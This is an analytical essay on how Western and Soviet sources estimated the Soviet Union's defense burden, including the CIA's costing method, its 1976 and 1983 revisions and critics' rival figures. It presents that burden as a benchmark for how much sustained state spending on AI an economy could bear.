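# The Soviet defense burden as a benchmark for sustained state spending on AI

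## What the Soviet defense burden measures and why it is compared with AI spending

The Soviet defense burden is the share of national output that the Soviet Union spent on its armed forces. For about forty years after the Second World War, that share was at a level most countries reach only in war. Most estimates are between 15 and 25 percent, though some are well below that. Analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), academic economists and Soviet officials never agreed on one figure.

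Economists have studied the Soviet defense burden mainly to understand the Cold War and the Soviet collapse. It also bears on how long a state could devote a Soviet-sized share of its output to artificial intelligence (AI), and what it would have to give up to do so. That share would be far more than any government now spends on AI. A program of that size would draw chips, electricity, builders and engineers away from other users year after year, much as the Soviet military drew away steel, electronics and engineers for decades in peacetime.

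Using the Soviet defense burden as a benchmark requires knowing how high it was, how long it lasted and how much damage it did, and each of these needs different evidence. The level is defense spending as a share of output in a given year. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison 2003) observes that even a share of one fifth has parallels among the other major economies only in the early years of the Second World War. Germany spent 23 percent of its national income on defense in 1939, and the US share rose from 11 percent in 1941 to 31 percent in 1942.

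In *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, Becker (1981) asked why the Soviet military budget had risen continuously for two decades while economic growth was slowing. Becker doubted that foreign threats explained much of the increase, and pointed to the leadership's priorities and a decision-making apparatus that preserved them. If that is right, how long a state sustains a spending program depends as much on who makes the decisions as on what the economy can support.

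Damage is the hardest to measure because the defense share in any one year does not reveal it. A CIA article on the choice between guns and butter that Soviet leaders faced in the 1980s introduced a measure called the dynamic burden of defense, the cumulative effect of military spending on economic performance. Harrison sets out two textbook cases in which the effect depends on where the military's extra resources come from. If they come out of household consumption, living standards are permanently lower than they would otherwise be, but output keeps growing at the old rate. If they come out of investment, growth slows while the capital stock adjusts to a smaller size, then recovers, starting from a lower level of output. On this reasoning, a state could carry a heavy burden for decades with little effect on its long-run growth rate, though Harrison allows that the Soviet economy may have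 been too rigid to behave as the textbook cases predict.

### How a command economy divided its output

In a command economy the state sets output targets, prices and the main uses of resources. Each year's output is still divided among household consumption, investment in new plant, machinery and housing, and the armed forces. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975) put the Soviet division in 1973 at 60 percent for consumption, 27 percent for investment, 7 percent for defense and 6 percent for everything else. A year later the agency raised its defense estimates sharply, and by those estimates the 7 percent is much too low. Even so, consumption took by far the largest share, and investment took more than defense.

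Harrison argues that money mattered a great deal in the Soviet economy, even though planners allotted many goods in physical units such as tons. The armed forces competed only with households for food and clothing, and only with firms for specialized machinery, but all three competed for fuel, electric power, building materials, transport and electrical components. Planners could decide how much cement to make without deciding who would get it, and the central plans were too coarse to assign each batch of goods to a user. The government decided who got what through the state budget, by giving ministries and the armed forces rubles to buy with. Stalin and his immediate associates seem to have spent far more time on the annual budgets for construction and weapons than on the supply plans, which they approved with little scrutiny.

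Households got what remained. In Harrison's simplified model, civilian consumption C is

C = (1 − a)X₁ + X₂ + (1 − b)X₃ − I − mM

Here X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the planned outputs of consumer goods, general-purpose goods and specialized machinery. The amounts of general-purpose goods needed to make one unit of consumer goods and one unit of machinery are a and b, respectively. I is civilian investment, M is military outlays, and m is the share of military outlays spent on goods (the rest is soldiers' pay). Once planners have set the three outputs and the leadership has set I and M, those choices determine consumption. A larger military budget lowers consumption, and only more output or less investment can make up the loss.

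Noren recounts in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that the agency's analysts concluded in 1963 that accelerating defense spending had over-committed Soviet resources at a time when harvests were also poor. In 1962, the Soviet government had raised meat prices by 30 percent, postponed scheduled income tax cuts to hold down consumer demand, and reduced housing construction.

The Soviet state could pay conscripts little because it punished desertion, but Harrison points out that the supply of consumer goods also limited their pay. A bigger defense budget left fewer goods in the shops, so raising soldiers' pay out of that budget would only have left them queuing for fewer goods with more rubles.

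Harrison thinks this account may overstate the power of the budget. Some Soviet prices were more flexible than official accounts implied, so a larger appropriation for construction or defense could raise prices while adding little real output. This may be why the armed forces did not always spend the increases they received. A sector's planned share of output could therefore differ somewhat from the share it received in real goods.

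### Dividing military spending by national output

The defense burden is military spending divided by national output, and the choice of denominator alone can double it. The CIA estimated Soviet military spending in 1980 at 94 billion rubles. Official Soviet statistics include three totals that could serve as the denominator.

| Denominator | What it counts | Size in 1980, billion rubles | Military share |
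|---|---|---|---|
| Gross national product (GNP) | All final goods and services | 619 | 15.2% |
| Net material product (NMP) | The Soviet measure of national income, without most services | 454.1 | 20.7% |
| State budget | All government outlays | 294.6 | 31.9% |

Every row describes the same military effort. GNP is the denominator to use for comparisons with other countries or with an AI program, because it is close to the gross domestic product that governments report today. When a Soviet figure is above 20 percent, the first thing to check is whether its author divided by NMP.

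Two former Soviet defense-industry officials later published a 1980 GNP figure of 661.9 billion rubles, higher than the official 619 billion. Using their figure would lower the CIA's estimate of the defense share to 14.2 percent. Harrison suspects a typing error, since an extra 6 and a misplaced decimal point would turn 619 into 661.9, and the lower figure fits better with the growth of output in the following years.

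The measured burden also depends on which prices are used. Established prices are the official Soviet prices, including taxes and subsidies. Factor cost values a good by the labor and capital used to make it, so it excludes indirect taxes and adds subsidies back. A heavily taxed coat therefore has an established price above its factor cost, and a subsidized missile has one below it. Harrison puts GNP at factor cost in 1980 at 560.8 billion rubles, or 90.6 percent of the total at established prices. Dividing the CIA's 94 billion by that smaller number gives 16.8 percent, but the result means little unless the 94 billion is also restated at factor cost, because the numerator and denominator must be in the same prices.

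In practice the adjustment was usually small. For its 1975 report the CIA credited conscripts with the average blue-collar wage, removed indirect taxes, added subsidies and assumed a uniform 12 percent return on capital. These changes raised the defense share by less than half a percentage point. The economist Abram Bergson, in earlier studies for the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, had found a wider gap for 1950 and 1955, with a defense share of 11 percent at factor cost and 9 percent at established prices.

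Switching from rubles to dollars changed the figure more. At American prices, the defense share for 1973 rose from 7 to 10 percent, largely because conscripts and weapons were cheap in the Soviet Union relative to food and clothing. The CIA's analysts rightly rejected the dollar share as a measure of burden, because the Soviet leadership paid Soviet costs for the labor and materials its forces used. Dollar figures are useful for comparing the size of two countries' forces.

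The size of the burden also depends on what counts as military. Harrison leaves out military construction, because an airfield or a dock can serve civilian traffic, and pensions, because they pay for past service. Soviet leaders probably defined defense more broadly than Western governments did, to include internal security troops, strategic stockpiles and space programs that a civilian agency would run in the United States. For the early 1970s, Noren reports a burden of 11 percent of GNP under the American definition and 13 percent under the Soviet one.

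### Three meanings of "burden"

People have used "burden" to mean more than defense's share of output, and the figure varies widely with the measure. *The Many Burdens of Defense in the Soviet Union*, a CIA essay by Greenslade from about 1970, collected the figures then in circulation. Defense took about 8 percent of GNP in rubles, or 11 percent in dollars, though these percentages predate the CIA's upward revision. It also took about 20 percent of the machinery that went to final users and about three quarters of all research and development. By a rougher calculation, it absorbed 9 percent of labor, 8 percent of steel and 5 percent of electric power. According to the agency's 1975 report, the military took about 90 percent of Soviet integrated circuits in 1970.

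Figures like these measure the burden as a share of scarce inputs, which makes it look much heavier than its share of GNP does. Greenslade distrusted them. The military's share of titanium is also high, but nobody treats that share as the cost of defense. Greenslade considered the proper measure to be opportunity cost, the value of the goods a country gives up to have its forces.

In a competitive market economy, the price of a gun is a fair measure of what people gave up for it. Suppose a gun costs $10, and the same resources could have made 11 pounds of butter or 4 pipe wrenches. If resources move freely to wherever they earn most, the butter or the wrenches would also sell for about $10 in total. In the Soviet Union, resources moved only when officials moved them, so the wrenches might be worth $8 and the butter $6, or $12. The gun's opportunity cost then depends on which alternative is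 considered.

Greenslade's cases show that the ruble cost of defense could differ greatly from what the country gave up for it. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev cut the army in 1955 and sent an equivalent number of people to the Virgin Lands, a campaign to farm new land, the gain in output was much larger than the saving on defense. By contrast, civilian industry could not have made good use of many more weapons scientists without overhauling its institutions, so the country may have given up less by keeping them in military research than their ruble cost implied. Greenslade compared this with ancient Sparta, where one class trained for war and another farmed to support it. Sparta would have had to be a different society for its warriors to work as civilians, which makes it hard to estimate what they would have produced.

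The Soviet military took nearly all the integrated circuits, but this does not prove that it harmed the civilian economy, since civilian factories might not have done much with them. Greenslade concluded that the ruble share of GNP, with a generous margin of error, is less misleading than any other single number. It is the best available measure of the level of the defense burden, but a poor guide to what the country would have gained by spending less.

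### From 1940 to Gorbachev's cuts

The defense burden was already heavy before the German invasion. Harrison puts it at 17 percent of GNP in 1940 and 28 percent in 1941, with spending and output both measured at prewar factor cost. Full wartime mobilization followed. By the CIA's 1975 figures, military spending was still 15 percent of GNP in 1951, and it grew by 4.8 percent a year over the first half of the 1950s. It then fell by 2.7 percent a year between 1956 and 1960 as the government demobilized some 4 million men, more than a quarter of whom went to the Virgin Lands.

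The buildup resumed in the 1960s, with two waves of strategic weapons as the Soviet Union tried to catch up with the United States. The CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a packet of papers for the White House, put military spending in 1984 at about twice its 1965 level after inflation. In constant prices, spending stayed at 13 to 14 percent of GNP because the economy grew about as fast. In current prices, it reached 14 to 16 percent by the early 1980s, since costs seem to have risen faster in the defense sector than elsewhere. The agency's older estimates had shown the share falling to 6 percent by 1974. It revised them far more because of new information about Soviet prices than because it had discovered more weapons.

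Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was the first leader since Khrushchev to attempt a large reduction in the defense burden. *The Soviet Economy in 1988* (1989), a joint report to Congress by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported that the economy had grown by only about 1.5 percent for the second year running and that the leadership was turning toward consumers. Gorbachev promised to cut military spending by 14.2 percent over two years, and the government also reduced state investment for the first time since the Second World War. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*, the defense minister was still claiming in March 1989 that the military received 3 percent of GNP, but on 30 May Gorbachev conceded that the figure was 9 percent. The economy began to collapse in 1990, after the leadership had decided to reduce the burden. Harrison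 takes that timing as a reason to doubt that the arms race alone brought down the Soviet system.

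## The CIA's estimates from counting and pricing Soviet forces

The Soviet government published one defense figure a year, a line in the state budget that covered only a fraction of what its forces cost. CIA analysts ignored it and estimated the total themselves from the forces they could observe. This building-block method, also called direct costing, produced the agency's figures for the Soviet defense burden, including the 94 billion rubles for 1980. It also led to two embarrassing corrections, in 1976 and 1983, and to a dispute that continued after the Soviet Union collapsed.

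### From a list of weapons to a share of GNP

The analysts listed the troops, weapons and activities that made up the Soviet forces in a given year, using satellite photographs and other intelligence. They then priced each item in dollars of a fixed base year, valuing a tank at what it would cost to build in an American factory and a soldier at American military pay. The sum was the dollar cost of the Soviet defense program.

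To compare that program with Soviet GNP, the analysts had to price the same list in rubles. Becker (1980), in *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure*, told a congressional subcommittee that they used Soviet prices wherever they had them. Where they had none, which was mainly a problem for weapons, they multiplied the dollar cost by a ruble-dollar ratio, the number of rubles an item cost in the Soviet Union for each dollar it would cost in the United States. Research and development was the one large item for which they relied on Soviet statistics. Finally, they adjusted for price changes since the base year and divided by GNP, which a separate office of CIA economists estimated. For items priced by conversion, the whole calculation is

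defense burden = p × Σ(qᵢ × dᵢ × rᵢ) ÷ GNP

Here qᵢ is the quantity of item i, dᵢ is its dollar price and rᵢ is its ruble-dollar ratio. The factor p is the change in military prices since the base year, and GNP is in current-year rubles.

An error in r distorts the result as much as an error in q. Suppose a country's only military expense is 1,000 new tanks a year, each of which would cost $500,000 to build in the United States. The dollar cost is $500 million. At a ratio of 0.4 rubles to the dollar, the tanks cost 200 million rubles, and if GNP is 4 billion rubles, the defense burden is 5 percent. If analysts then learn that the ratio for tanks should have been 0.8, the cost becomes 400 million rubles and the burden 10 percent. The army has as many tanks as before, but each one used twice as much of the country's output as the analysts had thought.

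The CIA used low ruble-dollar ratios in the 1960s. Its *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967), prepared for the agency's director, gives Soviet military and space spending for 1968 as at least 21 to 23 billion rubles, or about $60 billion, which is less than 0.4 rubles to the dollar. The ratio varied by type of weapon. It was about 0.6 for the missile defense system around Moscow, which the CIA priced at 100 million rubles or $165 million, and about 0.4 for interceptor aircraft, which it priced at 300 million rubles or $720 million.

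Few of these ratios came from actual weapons prices. According to *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), a Business Week article, the analysts mostly borrowed the prices of technologically related civilian goods. Their last full collection of Soviet civilian prices dated from a 1955 price reform, and for two decades they had updated it by estimating price trends. They also assumed that Soviet arms factories were much more efficient than civilian ones, which lowered the ratios for weapons.

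### The 1976 revision

In early 1975 the CIA still estimated the Soviet defense burden at 6 to 8 percent of GNP. That September, Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's director of net assessment, wrote to Richard Kaufman of the Joint Economic Committee of Congress that the true share was much more likely to be 10 to 20 percent. Marshall's paper, issued by the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975), gave large warships as an example of an underestimate. The CIA had estimated what the ships would cost to build in the United States, excluding weapons and electronics, and converted the result to rubles at a ratio that assumed Soviet shipyards were efficient. Its analysts later found from cost figures in unclassified Soviet publications that the ships cost more than twice as many rubles as estimated.

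Marshall also mentioned new intelligence on total Soviet defense spending, actual and planned, for several years. The totals were about double the CIA's estimates for the same years. Some of the gap came from categories of spending that the CIA had left out for lack of information, but Marshall thought the gap was too large for these omissions to explain fully. Either the analysts had missed some resources or they had priced the ones they counted too low.

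The CIA published its revised estimates in May 1976. Noren gives the figures in constant 1970 prices, using the broad definition of defense that Soviet officials might have used. The CIA raised its estimate of spending in 1970 from 29 billion rubles to between 40 and 50 billion, and in 1975 from 34 billion to between 55 and 60 billion. It also raised its estimate of annual spending growth from 3 percent to between 4 and 5 percent, and its estimate of the defense burden since 1970 from under 8 percent of GNP to between 11 and 13 percent.

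The CIA said that about 90 percent of the increase came from a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs, and very little from the discovery of larger programs. It therefore did not change its view of Soviet military strength, but it now estimated that those forces cost the Soviet economy far more than it had previously thought. Its dollar estimates stayed roughly the same because they do not depend on ruble-dollar ratios.

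Business Week published a breakdown of the change for 1975. Its totals are lower than Noren's, apparently because they follow the narrower American definition of defense.

| Category, 1975 | Before revision, billion rubles | After revision, billion rubles | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 | 9% |
| Troop pay, food and personal equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 | 24% |
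| Maintenance and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 | 156% |
| Weapons and military construction | 5.5 | 21.0 | 282% |
| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 | 91% |

The CIA's explanation did not account for the whole increase in the last category, weapons and construction. Edward Proctor, a deputy director of the agency, had told Congress that Soviet arms production was about half as efficient as the analysts had thought. Halving the efficiency doubles the cost, which would raise weapons and construction from 5.5 to 11 billion rubles. The new figure was 21 billion, so 10 of the 25 billion rubles added to the total remained unexplained. Some CIA spokesmen replied that the pricing errors were worst for high-technology weapons. Steven Rosefielde, an economist at the University of North Carolina, agreed but thought this left much of the error unexplained. If the rest came from better or more numerous weapons, the CIA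 had been wrong to say that it did not need to revise its assessment of Soviet strength.

In the warship case, a single correction to prices had more than doubled the estimated cost, which makes the agency's account more believable than Business Week allowed. Noren adds that the analysts re-costed almost all Soviet weapons, and that research on maintenance practices and military manpower also raised the estimates. Outsiders could not check any of this because the prices and quantities were secret.

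A larger defense figure also meant that some other part of Soviet GNP had to be smaller, most likely civilian investment. Business Week reported a suspicion that analysts had been counting much of the missing military spending as civilian investment. Herbert Block, an economist at the State Department, expected the correction to lower estimated annual GNP growth by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

People in Washington drew opposite lessons from the revision. As Becker describes it, those who already feared Soviet power took the higher burden as proof of a drive for military superiority. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, thought it showed that the Soviet leadership would find it hard to expand its forces much further. The revision also damaged the CIA's credibility. An assistant secretary of defense told an outside panel reviewing the agency's work that distrust of the spending estimates was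 growing, especially of the comparison with GNP. In Noren's view, the agency lost credibility just as better intelligence collection was making its counts of Soviet forces much more accurate.

### The leaked figure for 1970

William T. Lee, a former CIA analyst who became one of the agency's fiercest critics, maintained that the CIA had revised its estimates only because it had seen the Soviet government's own figures. Several such figures had reached the West through defectors and intelligence operations. Lee called them the "benchmark" data, and Harrison lists them as 50 billion rubles for 1970, about 58 billion for 1972, about 100 billion for 1980 and more than 150 billion for 1982. The 1970 figure was far above the CIA's estimate at the time and is at the top of the revised range.

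Business Week's account supports Lee. By early 1975, it reported, a joint task force from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), its Pentagon counterpart, had sharply raised the estimate for weapons but trimmed other items, so the estimate of total spending stayed at about 6 percent of GNP. Then one analyst from each agency got permission to go into the field and look for classified Soviet figures. They came back with evidence that the CIA's total for 1970 was about half what it should have been. Daniel Graham, a former director of the DIA, said officials had wanted to suppress the evidence until James Schlesinger, who had been secretary of defense, insisted on a proper review.

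The CIA replied that the repricing was already under way and would have led to the same result without the leak. Marshall's paper partly supports both sides. It shows that the agency had learned from open Soviet publications that its warship prices were too low, and that by September 1975 analysts were also weighing information about total spending. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Reagan Defense Budget* gives a third version, crediting Lee's own work.

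The analysts probably did not simply double everything to match the leaked total, as Business Week suggested they might have, because in the magazine's own table research rose by 9 percent while weapons and construction nearly quadrupled. Most likely, they had begun to find errors in their prices but would have corrected them more slowly, and perhaps less fully, without a Soviet total to aim at. The story of suppression needs some caution because Graham, its main named witness, had long opposed the CIA's estimates.

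If the leaked figure did guide the revision, their agreement doesn't independently confirm either one. The later benchmarks are a better test, though the results are mixed. For 1980, Lee's figure of about 100 billion rubles is close to the CIA's 94 billion in current prices. The 1982 figure is about 50 percent higher than the 1980 one. The CIA's counts of Soviet forces don't suggest an increase of that size in two years, so a change in prices or in what the figure covered is a more plausible explanation than a sudden buildup.

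### The procurement plateau

After raising its estimates, the CIA predicted that Soviet defense spending would keep climbing. Its *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) projected that spending would continue to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year into the 1980s, even as economic growth slowed to 3 or 3.5 percent. An April 1981 study that drew on more than 40 research projects also concluded that spending would have to rise through the decade to support the weapons under development and Soviet military requirements.

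The growth that CIA analysts were projecting had already stopped. Noren reports that when they went back over the estimates in 1982, they found that weapons purchases had leveled off after 1975. In 1983 the agency announced that Soviet procurement had been flat since 1976 and that total defense spending had grown much more slowly than it had said. It released the new estimates only after a careful internal review of the weapon counts behind them. Senior CIA officials strongly resisted the new estimates, as did the Defense Department, where President Reagan's military buildup was accelerating.

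Even at that plateau, by the CIA's count, Soviet forces bought 1,100 intercontinental missiles, more than 700 submarine-launched missiles, about 300 bombers, 5,000 fighters and more than 15,000 tanks between 1976 and 1983. Defense's share of GNP did not fall, because the economy slowed at about the same time.

To judge how long a state can sustain such an effort, it matters why procurement stopped growing. The plateau marks a limit of the command economy if factories could not deliver, but the economy might have supported more if the leadership had decided that it had enough. CIA's *Soviet Force Modernization in the 1980s* acknowledges that the analysts did not know the cause and that this made their forecasts less certain. The agency's early explanations included trouble with new technology, transport bottlenecks, shortages of energy and raw materials, and possibly a policy decision.

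Opinion then shifted toward the view that Soviet leaders had chosen the slowdown. A later CIA study, summarized in the newspaper article *CIA Study Shows 2% Rise in Soviet Military Budget*, argued that the plateau from 1977 to 1983 had probably lasted too long for bottlenecks alone to explain it. Robert Gates, the agency's deputy director, suggested that Soviet leaders in the mid-1970s may have considered the foreign threat manageable and the existing rate of weapons buying sufficient. An unpublished CIA draft went further, arguing that planners had most plausibly written the slower growth into the five-year plan for 1976–80. After the Cold War, Noren still listed the cause of the slowdown among the open questions for historians.

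### How the choice of prices changes the trend

By the end of the 1980s, the CIA had estimates in constant 1982 prices for almost the whole Cold War. They show the defense burden falling from 24 percent of GNP in 1951 to 14 percent in 1959, then staying between 14 and 16 percent from 1960 to 1990. Before the 1976 revision, according to Business Week, the agency had put the mid-1950s share at only about 12 percent. Although the share changed little after 1960, spending grew quickly in the 1960s, more slowly in the 1970s, and faster again for three years after Gorbachev came to power, before the cuts began.

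In other estimates, the burden kept rising. Ofer's *Soviet Economic Growth* puts it at perhaps under 10 percent at the end of the 1950s, roughly 13 percent by 1970 and 15 to 17 percent in the early 1980s. A 1986 joint CIA–DIA report, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, estimated that it rose from 12–14 percent in the early 1970s to the same 15–17 percent.

These series can disagree about the trend without disagreeing about a single tank, because the price of weapons changed relative to the price of everything else. Take an economy that makes 10 units of arms and 90 units of civilian goods, all priced at 1 ruble. Ten years later it makes twice as much of both. Civilian prices are the same, but a unit of arms now costs 1.5 rubles. The defense burden can then follow any of these paths:

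| Prices used | First year | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of each year | 10% | 14.3% |
| First-year prices throughout | 10% | 10% |
| Later prices throughout | 14.3% | 14.3% |

A series in constant prices shows whether the volume of military goods grew faster than the economy. A series in current prices adds the change in their relative cost:

burden in current prices = burden in constant prices × (rise in military prices ÷ rise in all prices)

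Here both price rises are multiples of the base-year level, so a value of 1.5 means that prices are 50 percent higher.

The Soviet figures fit this pattern. After 1965 the CIA's estimate of the defense burden was flat in constant prices but rose in current ones, so changes in relative prices must explain much of the rise after 1970. They may also explain why Ofer's starting figure for the late 1950s is so far below the 14 percent that the CIA calculated for 1959 in 1982 prices.

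The base year chosen for constant prices can also affect the trend, because new and complicated weapons make up more of the total in some years' prices than in others'. Noren thinks this effect was small. With an earlier base year, defense spending and GNP would both grow slightly faster, and the defense burden would be slightly lower.

Becker preferred current prices for judging what the Soviet economy was giving up, and the CIA agreed, as long as Soviet prices reflected real costs. He therefore warned in 1980 that estimates in 1970 prices were diverging from the burden Soviet leaders actually faced. In current prices, the burden grew in the late 1970s, while the forces received hardly any more weapons each year than before.

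### Comparing Soviet and American spending in dollars

The dollar estimates had a different purpose, which was to compare the size of the Soviet military effort with the American one. In 1977 Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, called them the best single measure for that comparison. The Pentagon had also used them in the 1960s to work out whether it could afford to defend American cities against a nuclear attack. Noren, citing the journalist Fred Kaplan, reports the Pentagon's finding that for each dollar the Soviet Union added to its attacking forces, the United States would have to spend three to protect 70 percent of its industry.

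By these estimates, the Soviet program had been larger than the American one every year since 1971. Marshall put the gap for 1974 at 20 percent or more. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put the Soviet program for 1976 at about $120 billion, a third more than American spending, or about 40 percent more excluding pensions. The CIA later raised its estimate of the gap for that year to 50 percent. By 1983 the gap had shrunk to about 15 percent, when the agency put Soviet activities at $235 billion and American outlays at $204 billion.

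The economist Franklyn Holzman argued from 1980 onward that the CIA's comparisons of Soviet and American defense spending were biased by their choice of currency. Each country buys more of what is cheap at home. The Soviet Union had many cheap conscripts, while the United States had expensive volunteers and relied more on advanced equipment. Pricing Soviet conscripts at American wages therefore greatly raises the estimated cost of the Soviet army.

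A made-up example shows how much the choice of prices can change the comparison. Suppose the Soviet Union has 4 million soldiers and 1,000 new aircraft, and the United States has 2 million soldiers and 2,000 new aircraft. In the United States, a soldier costs $10,000 and an aircraft $10 million. At those prices, the Soviet forces cost $50 billion and the American forces $40 billion, so the Soviet effort looks 25 percent larger. In the Soviet Union, a soldier costs 1,000 rubles and an aircraft 8 million rubles. At those prices, the Soviet forces cost 12 billion rubles and the American forces 18 billion, so the Soviet effort looks a third smaller. Both results are valid, and economists call the discrepancy between them the index-number problem.

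The CIA accepted the principle. Its rough calculations in rubles did show a smaller Soviet lead, and Becker thought that more detailed ones would probably show an even smaller one. The agency did not do them because Soviet industry could make some American weapons only with great difficulty or not at all, so their ruble prices would be huge or impossible to define. Becker doubted that there were many of these weapons and suggested leaving them out of both totals. He also saw very little demand in Washington for such calculations. George Keegan, the Air Force's intelligence chief, had written in 1976 that comparisons in rubles were rather meaningless to Americans, who did not spend rubles.

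Marshall thought the dollar estimates erred in the other direction. The American figures came from budget documents that listed everything, down to environmental programs and retired soldiers' benefits. The Soviet figures included only what intelligence analysts had seen or inferred, and a recent review had found that past estimates missed about 600,000 military personnel. Both men can be right, since Holzman objected to the prices and Marshall to the quantities, but it is hard to say which error was larger. Marshall had little confidence in the absolute size of the dollar figures but trusted their general trend.

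Holzman's objection is a good reason not to treat a 50 percent lead in dollars as a sign of how much defense strained the Soviet economy, but it does not apply to the defense burden, which is a share of Soviet output at Soviet prices. Marshall's objection affects both measures. The dollar and ruble estimates started from the same list of forces, and anything missing from that list made both too low.

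### What the method may have missed

Lee and Rosefielde argued that the CIA's ruble estimates were too low, mainly because of how the agency handled improvements in weapon quality. When a new fighter costs 3 million rubles and the one it replaces cost 2 million, an analyst has to decide how much of the difference paid for a better aircraft and how much was inflation. Counting it all as quality raises the real value of a fighter by half, while counting it all as inflation leaves that value unchanged. Lee and Rosefielde argued that the CIA attributed too much of such price increases to inflation and so missed much of the growth in Soviet military power.

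The choice makes a large difference over time. The Heritage Foundation cited Lee as finding that Soviet procurement had grown by 14 percent a year since 1970. At that rate, procurement would nearly quadruple in a decade, and there would have been no plateau. By the CIA's constant-price estimates, it grew by less than 50 percent from 1965 to 1984.

Some evidence supported the critics. Soviet vehicles that Israel captured in the 1973 war were more sophisticated than American analysts had expected. Marshall also reported that the Soviet tanks and tactical aircraft introduced since the mid-1960s were substantially more complex and capable than the models they replaced. But this does not show that quality rose as fast as price, and outsiders had little to test that claim with because the Soviet state kept its weapons prices secret. The dispute matters less for the burden in current prices, which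 includes the full price of a fighter whether the money bought a better radar or covered a factory's higher costs. Lee and Rosefielde believed, however, that the CIA had also missed part of the total rise in weapons prices, which would make its estimate of the burden too low as well.

Their other main criticism was that the estimates were incomplete. The method counted only what analysts could identify, so its total was more likely to be too low than too high. Marshall's paper gives several examples. Civilian organizations paid for most of a national program of military training for young people, which employed 75,000 to 100,000 instructors. The government placed some civilian factories in remote areas partly to protect them in a war, which made them more expensive to build and supply. Forces along the Chinese border, far from suppliers and in a harsh climate, cost at least 50 percent more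 than similar forces elsewhere, and the estimates did not fully reflect this. Factories that made both military and civilian goods reportedly divided their overhead costs according to labor, which shifted some of the cost of weapons onto civilian products.

Becker thought some undercounting was possible or even likely, but saw little evidence that it was large. Errors in pricing might partly offset it, and few critics thought the estimates were too high. Some of Marshall's examples are indirect costs, which Becker would leave out of military spending and consider separately when judging the burden.

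Among the CIA's defenders, Harrison names Donald Burton, who replied to Rosefielde on the agency's behalf in 1983, and Derk Swain, who conceded in 1990 that the estimates were of uneven reliability but pointed out that other sources corroborated them and other intelligence services accepted them. James Steiner defended them against Holzman in the same year. Firth and Noren's *Soviet defense spending* (1998), published after the agency had stopped making the estimates, gives a full history of them. The exchanges were bitter, and Lee and Rosefielde each suggested that the CIA had gone along with a Soviet disinformation campaign. Rosefielde thought this had left America unprepared for war, while Lee thought it had led to too much arms control, since the Soviet economy was already near its limit and only the United States could have expanded its forces further.

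Yet the rival ruble totals were close. For 1980 the CIA estimated 94 billion rubles, or 15.2 percent of GNP. Lee, whose method started from Soviet statistics on machinery, estimated 93 to 106 billion, or 15.0 to 17.1 percent. Harrison finds this closeness ironic, given the ill feeling on both sides. Lee and Rosefielde took it as proof that the CIA had been forced toward their figures. By 1980 the two sides disagreed much more about how much military power the rubles had bought than about how many rubles the Soviet military was spending.

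## Estimates from Soviet statistics, officials and leaked documents

Few economists outside Western governments could see the intelligence behind the CIA's building-block estimates, so most of the agency's rivals worked from published Soviet figures. They began with the official defense budget, which few people believed. Every year in the 1970s and early 1980s, the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, voted between 17 and 18 billion rubles for defense. The 17.1 billion for 1980 was 2.8 percent of GNP. According to the Hoover Institution's account of the defense budget, drawn from its archives, Soviet citizens spent more than that on sugar and sweets in state shops.

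The trend in the published Soviet defense figure was as implausible as its level. The British defense secretary, Francis Pym, told Parliament that the figure had fallen from 17.9 billion rubles in 1972 to 17.2 billion in 1979 (Hansard 1980). Soviet forces grew and replaced much of their equipment in those years. Britain ignored the figure and estimated the cost of the forces itself, using a method much like the CIA's and getting close to the same results.

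### How the published budget concealed the spending

Soviet leaders falsified military budgets as early as the Geneva disarmament talks of the early 1930s. *The Soviet military-economic effort during the second five-year plan (1933-1937)* (Harrison and Davies, 1997) reports that the government claimed military spending of 1,421 million rubles for 1933, when the true figure was 4,299 million. After the Nazis took power in Germany, the leadership wanted to look strong, and by 1936 the published budget matched the real one. Even then, it left out investment in arms factories, which appeared under the heading "national economy."

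After the war, the government hid military spending mainly under the same heading. Harrison takes the details from Iurii Masliukov and Evgenii Glubokov, the two former defense-industry officials who also published the doubtful GNP figure for 1980. By their account, the government moved weapons purchases and military research out of the defense line and into the budget for financing the national economy, among the subsidies and investments for civilian industry. The defense line then covered mainly the cost of running and maintaining the forces.

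Masliukov and Glubokov say the Soviet Union published a falsely low military budget to make its arms control proposals look sincere. It proposed mutual cuts in military budgets in 1964 and eight more times between 1973 and 1987. They imply that the falsification began in or after 1963. But their figure for 1960 is 15.3 billion rubles, against 9.3 billion in the published budget, and Harrison reasons that so large a gap must have taken several years to develop.

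Few Soviet officials, if any, knew the real total of defense spending. By the 1970s even most members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had no access to the defense budget, according to the book *Secret Leviathan* (reviewed in Åslund 2023). One military source named four men who were supposed to know the total: the party leader, the prime minister, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff. Harrison (2017), in *Secrecy and State Capacity*, concludes that nobody knew it, because the costs were spread across too many headings for anyone to find them all. If so, a former official's recollection of "the true figure" may be just another estimate, usually with no explanation of its method.

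### Decoding the published statistics

Some analysts worked around the concealment by starting from the published budget and adding what it left out. They treated the official 17 billion rubles as the pay and upkeep of the troops, then added a share of other budget headings, of state reserves and of national investment to cover weapons, construction and research. Using methods of this kind, the DIA estimated defense spending in 1980 at 96 to 107 billion rubles, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated it at 48.7 billion.

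Two teams can start from the same budget and reach estimates that differ by a factor of two, depending mostly on how much of each civilian heading they assume to be military. SIPRI also published a higher estimate. Its volume *The Soviet Defence Enigma* put spending at probably five to seven times the official level, as Foyen reported in *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*. The official level was barely 2 percent of gross domestic product, so the estimate implies roughly 10 to 14 percent.

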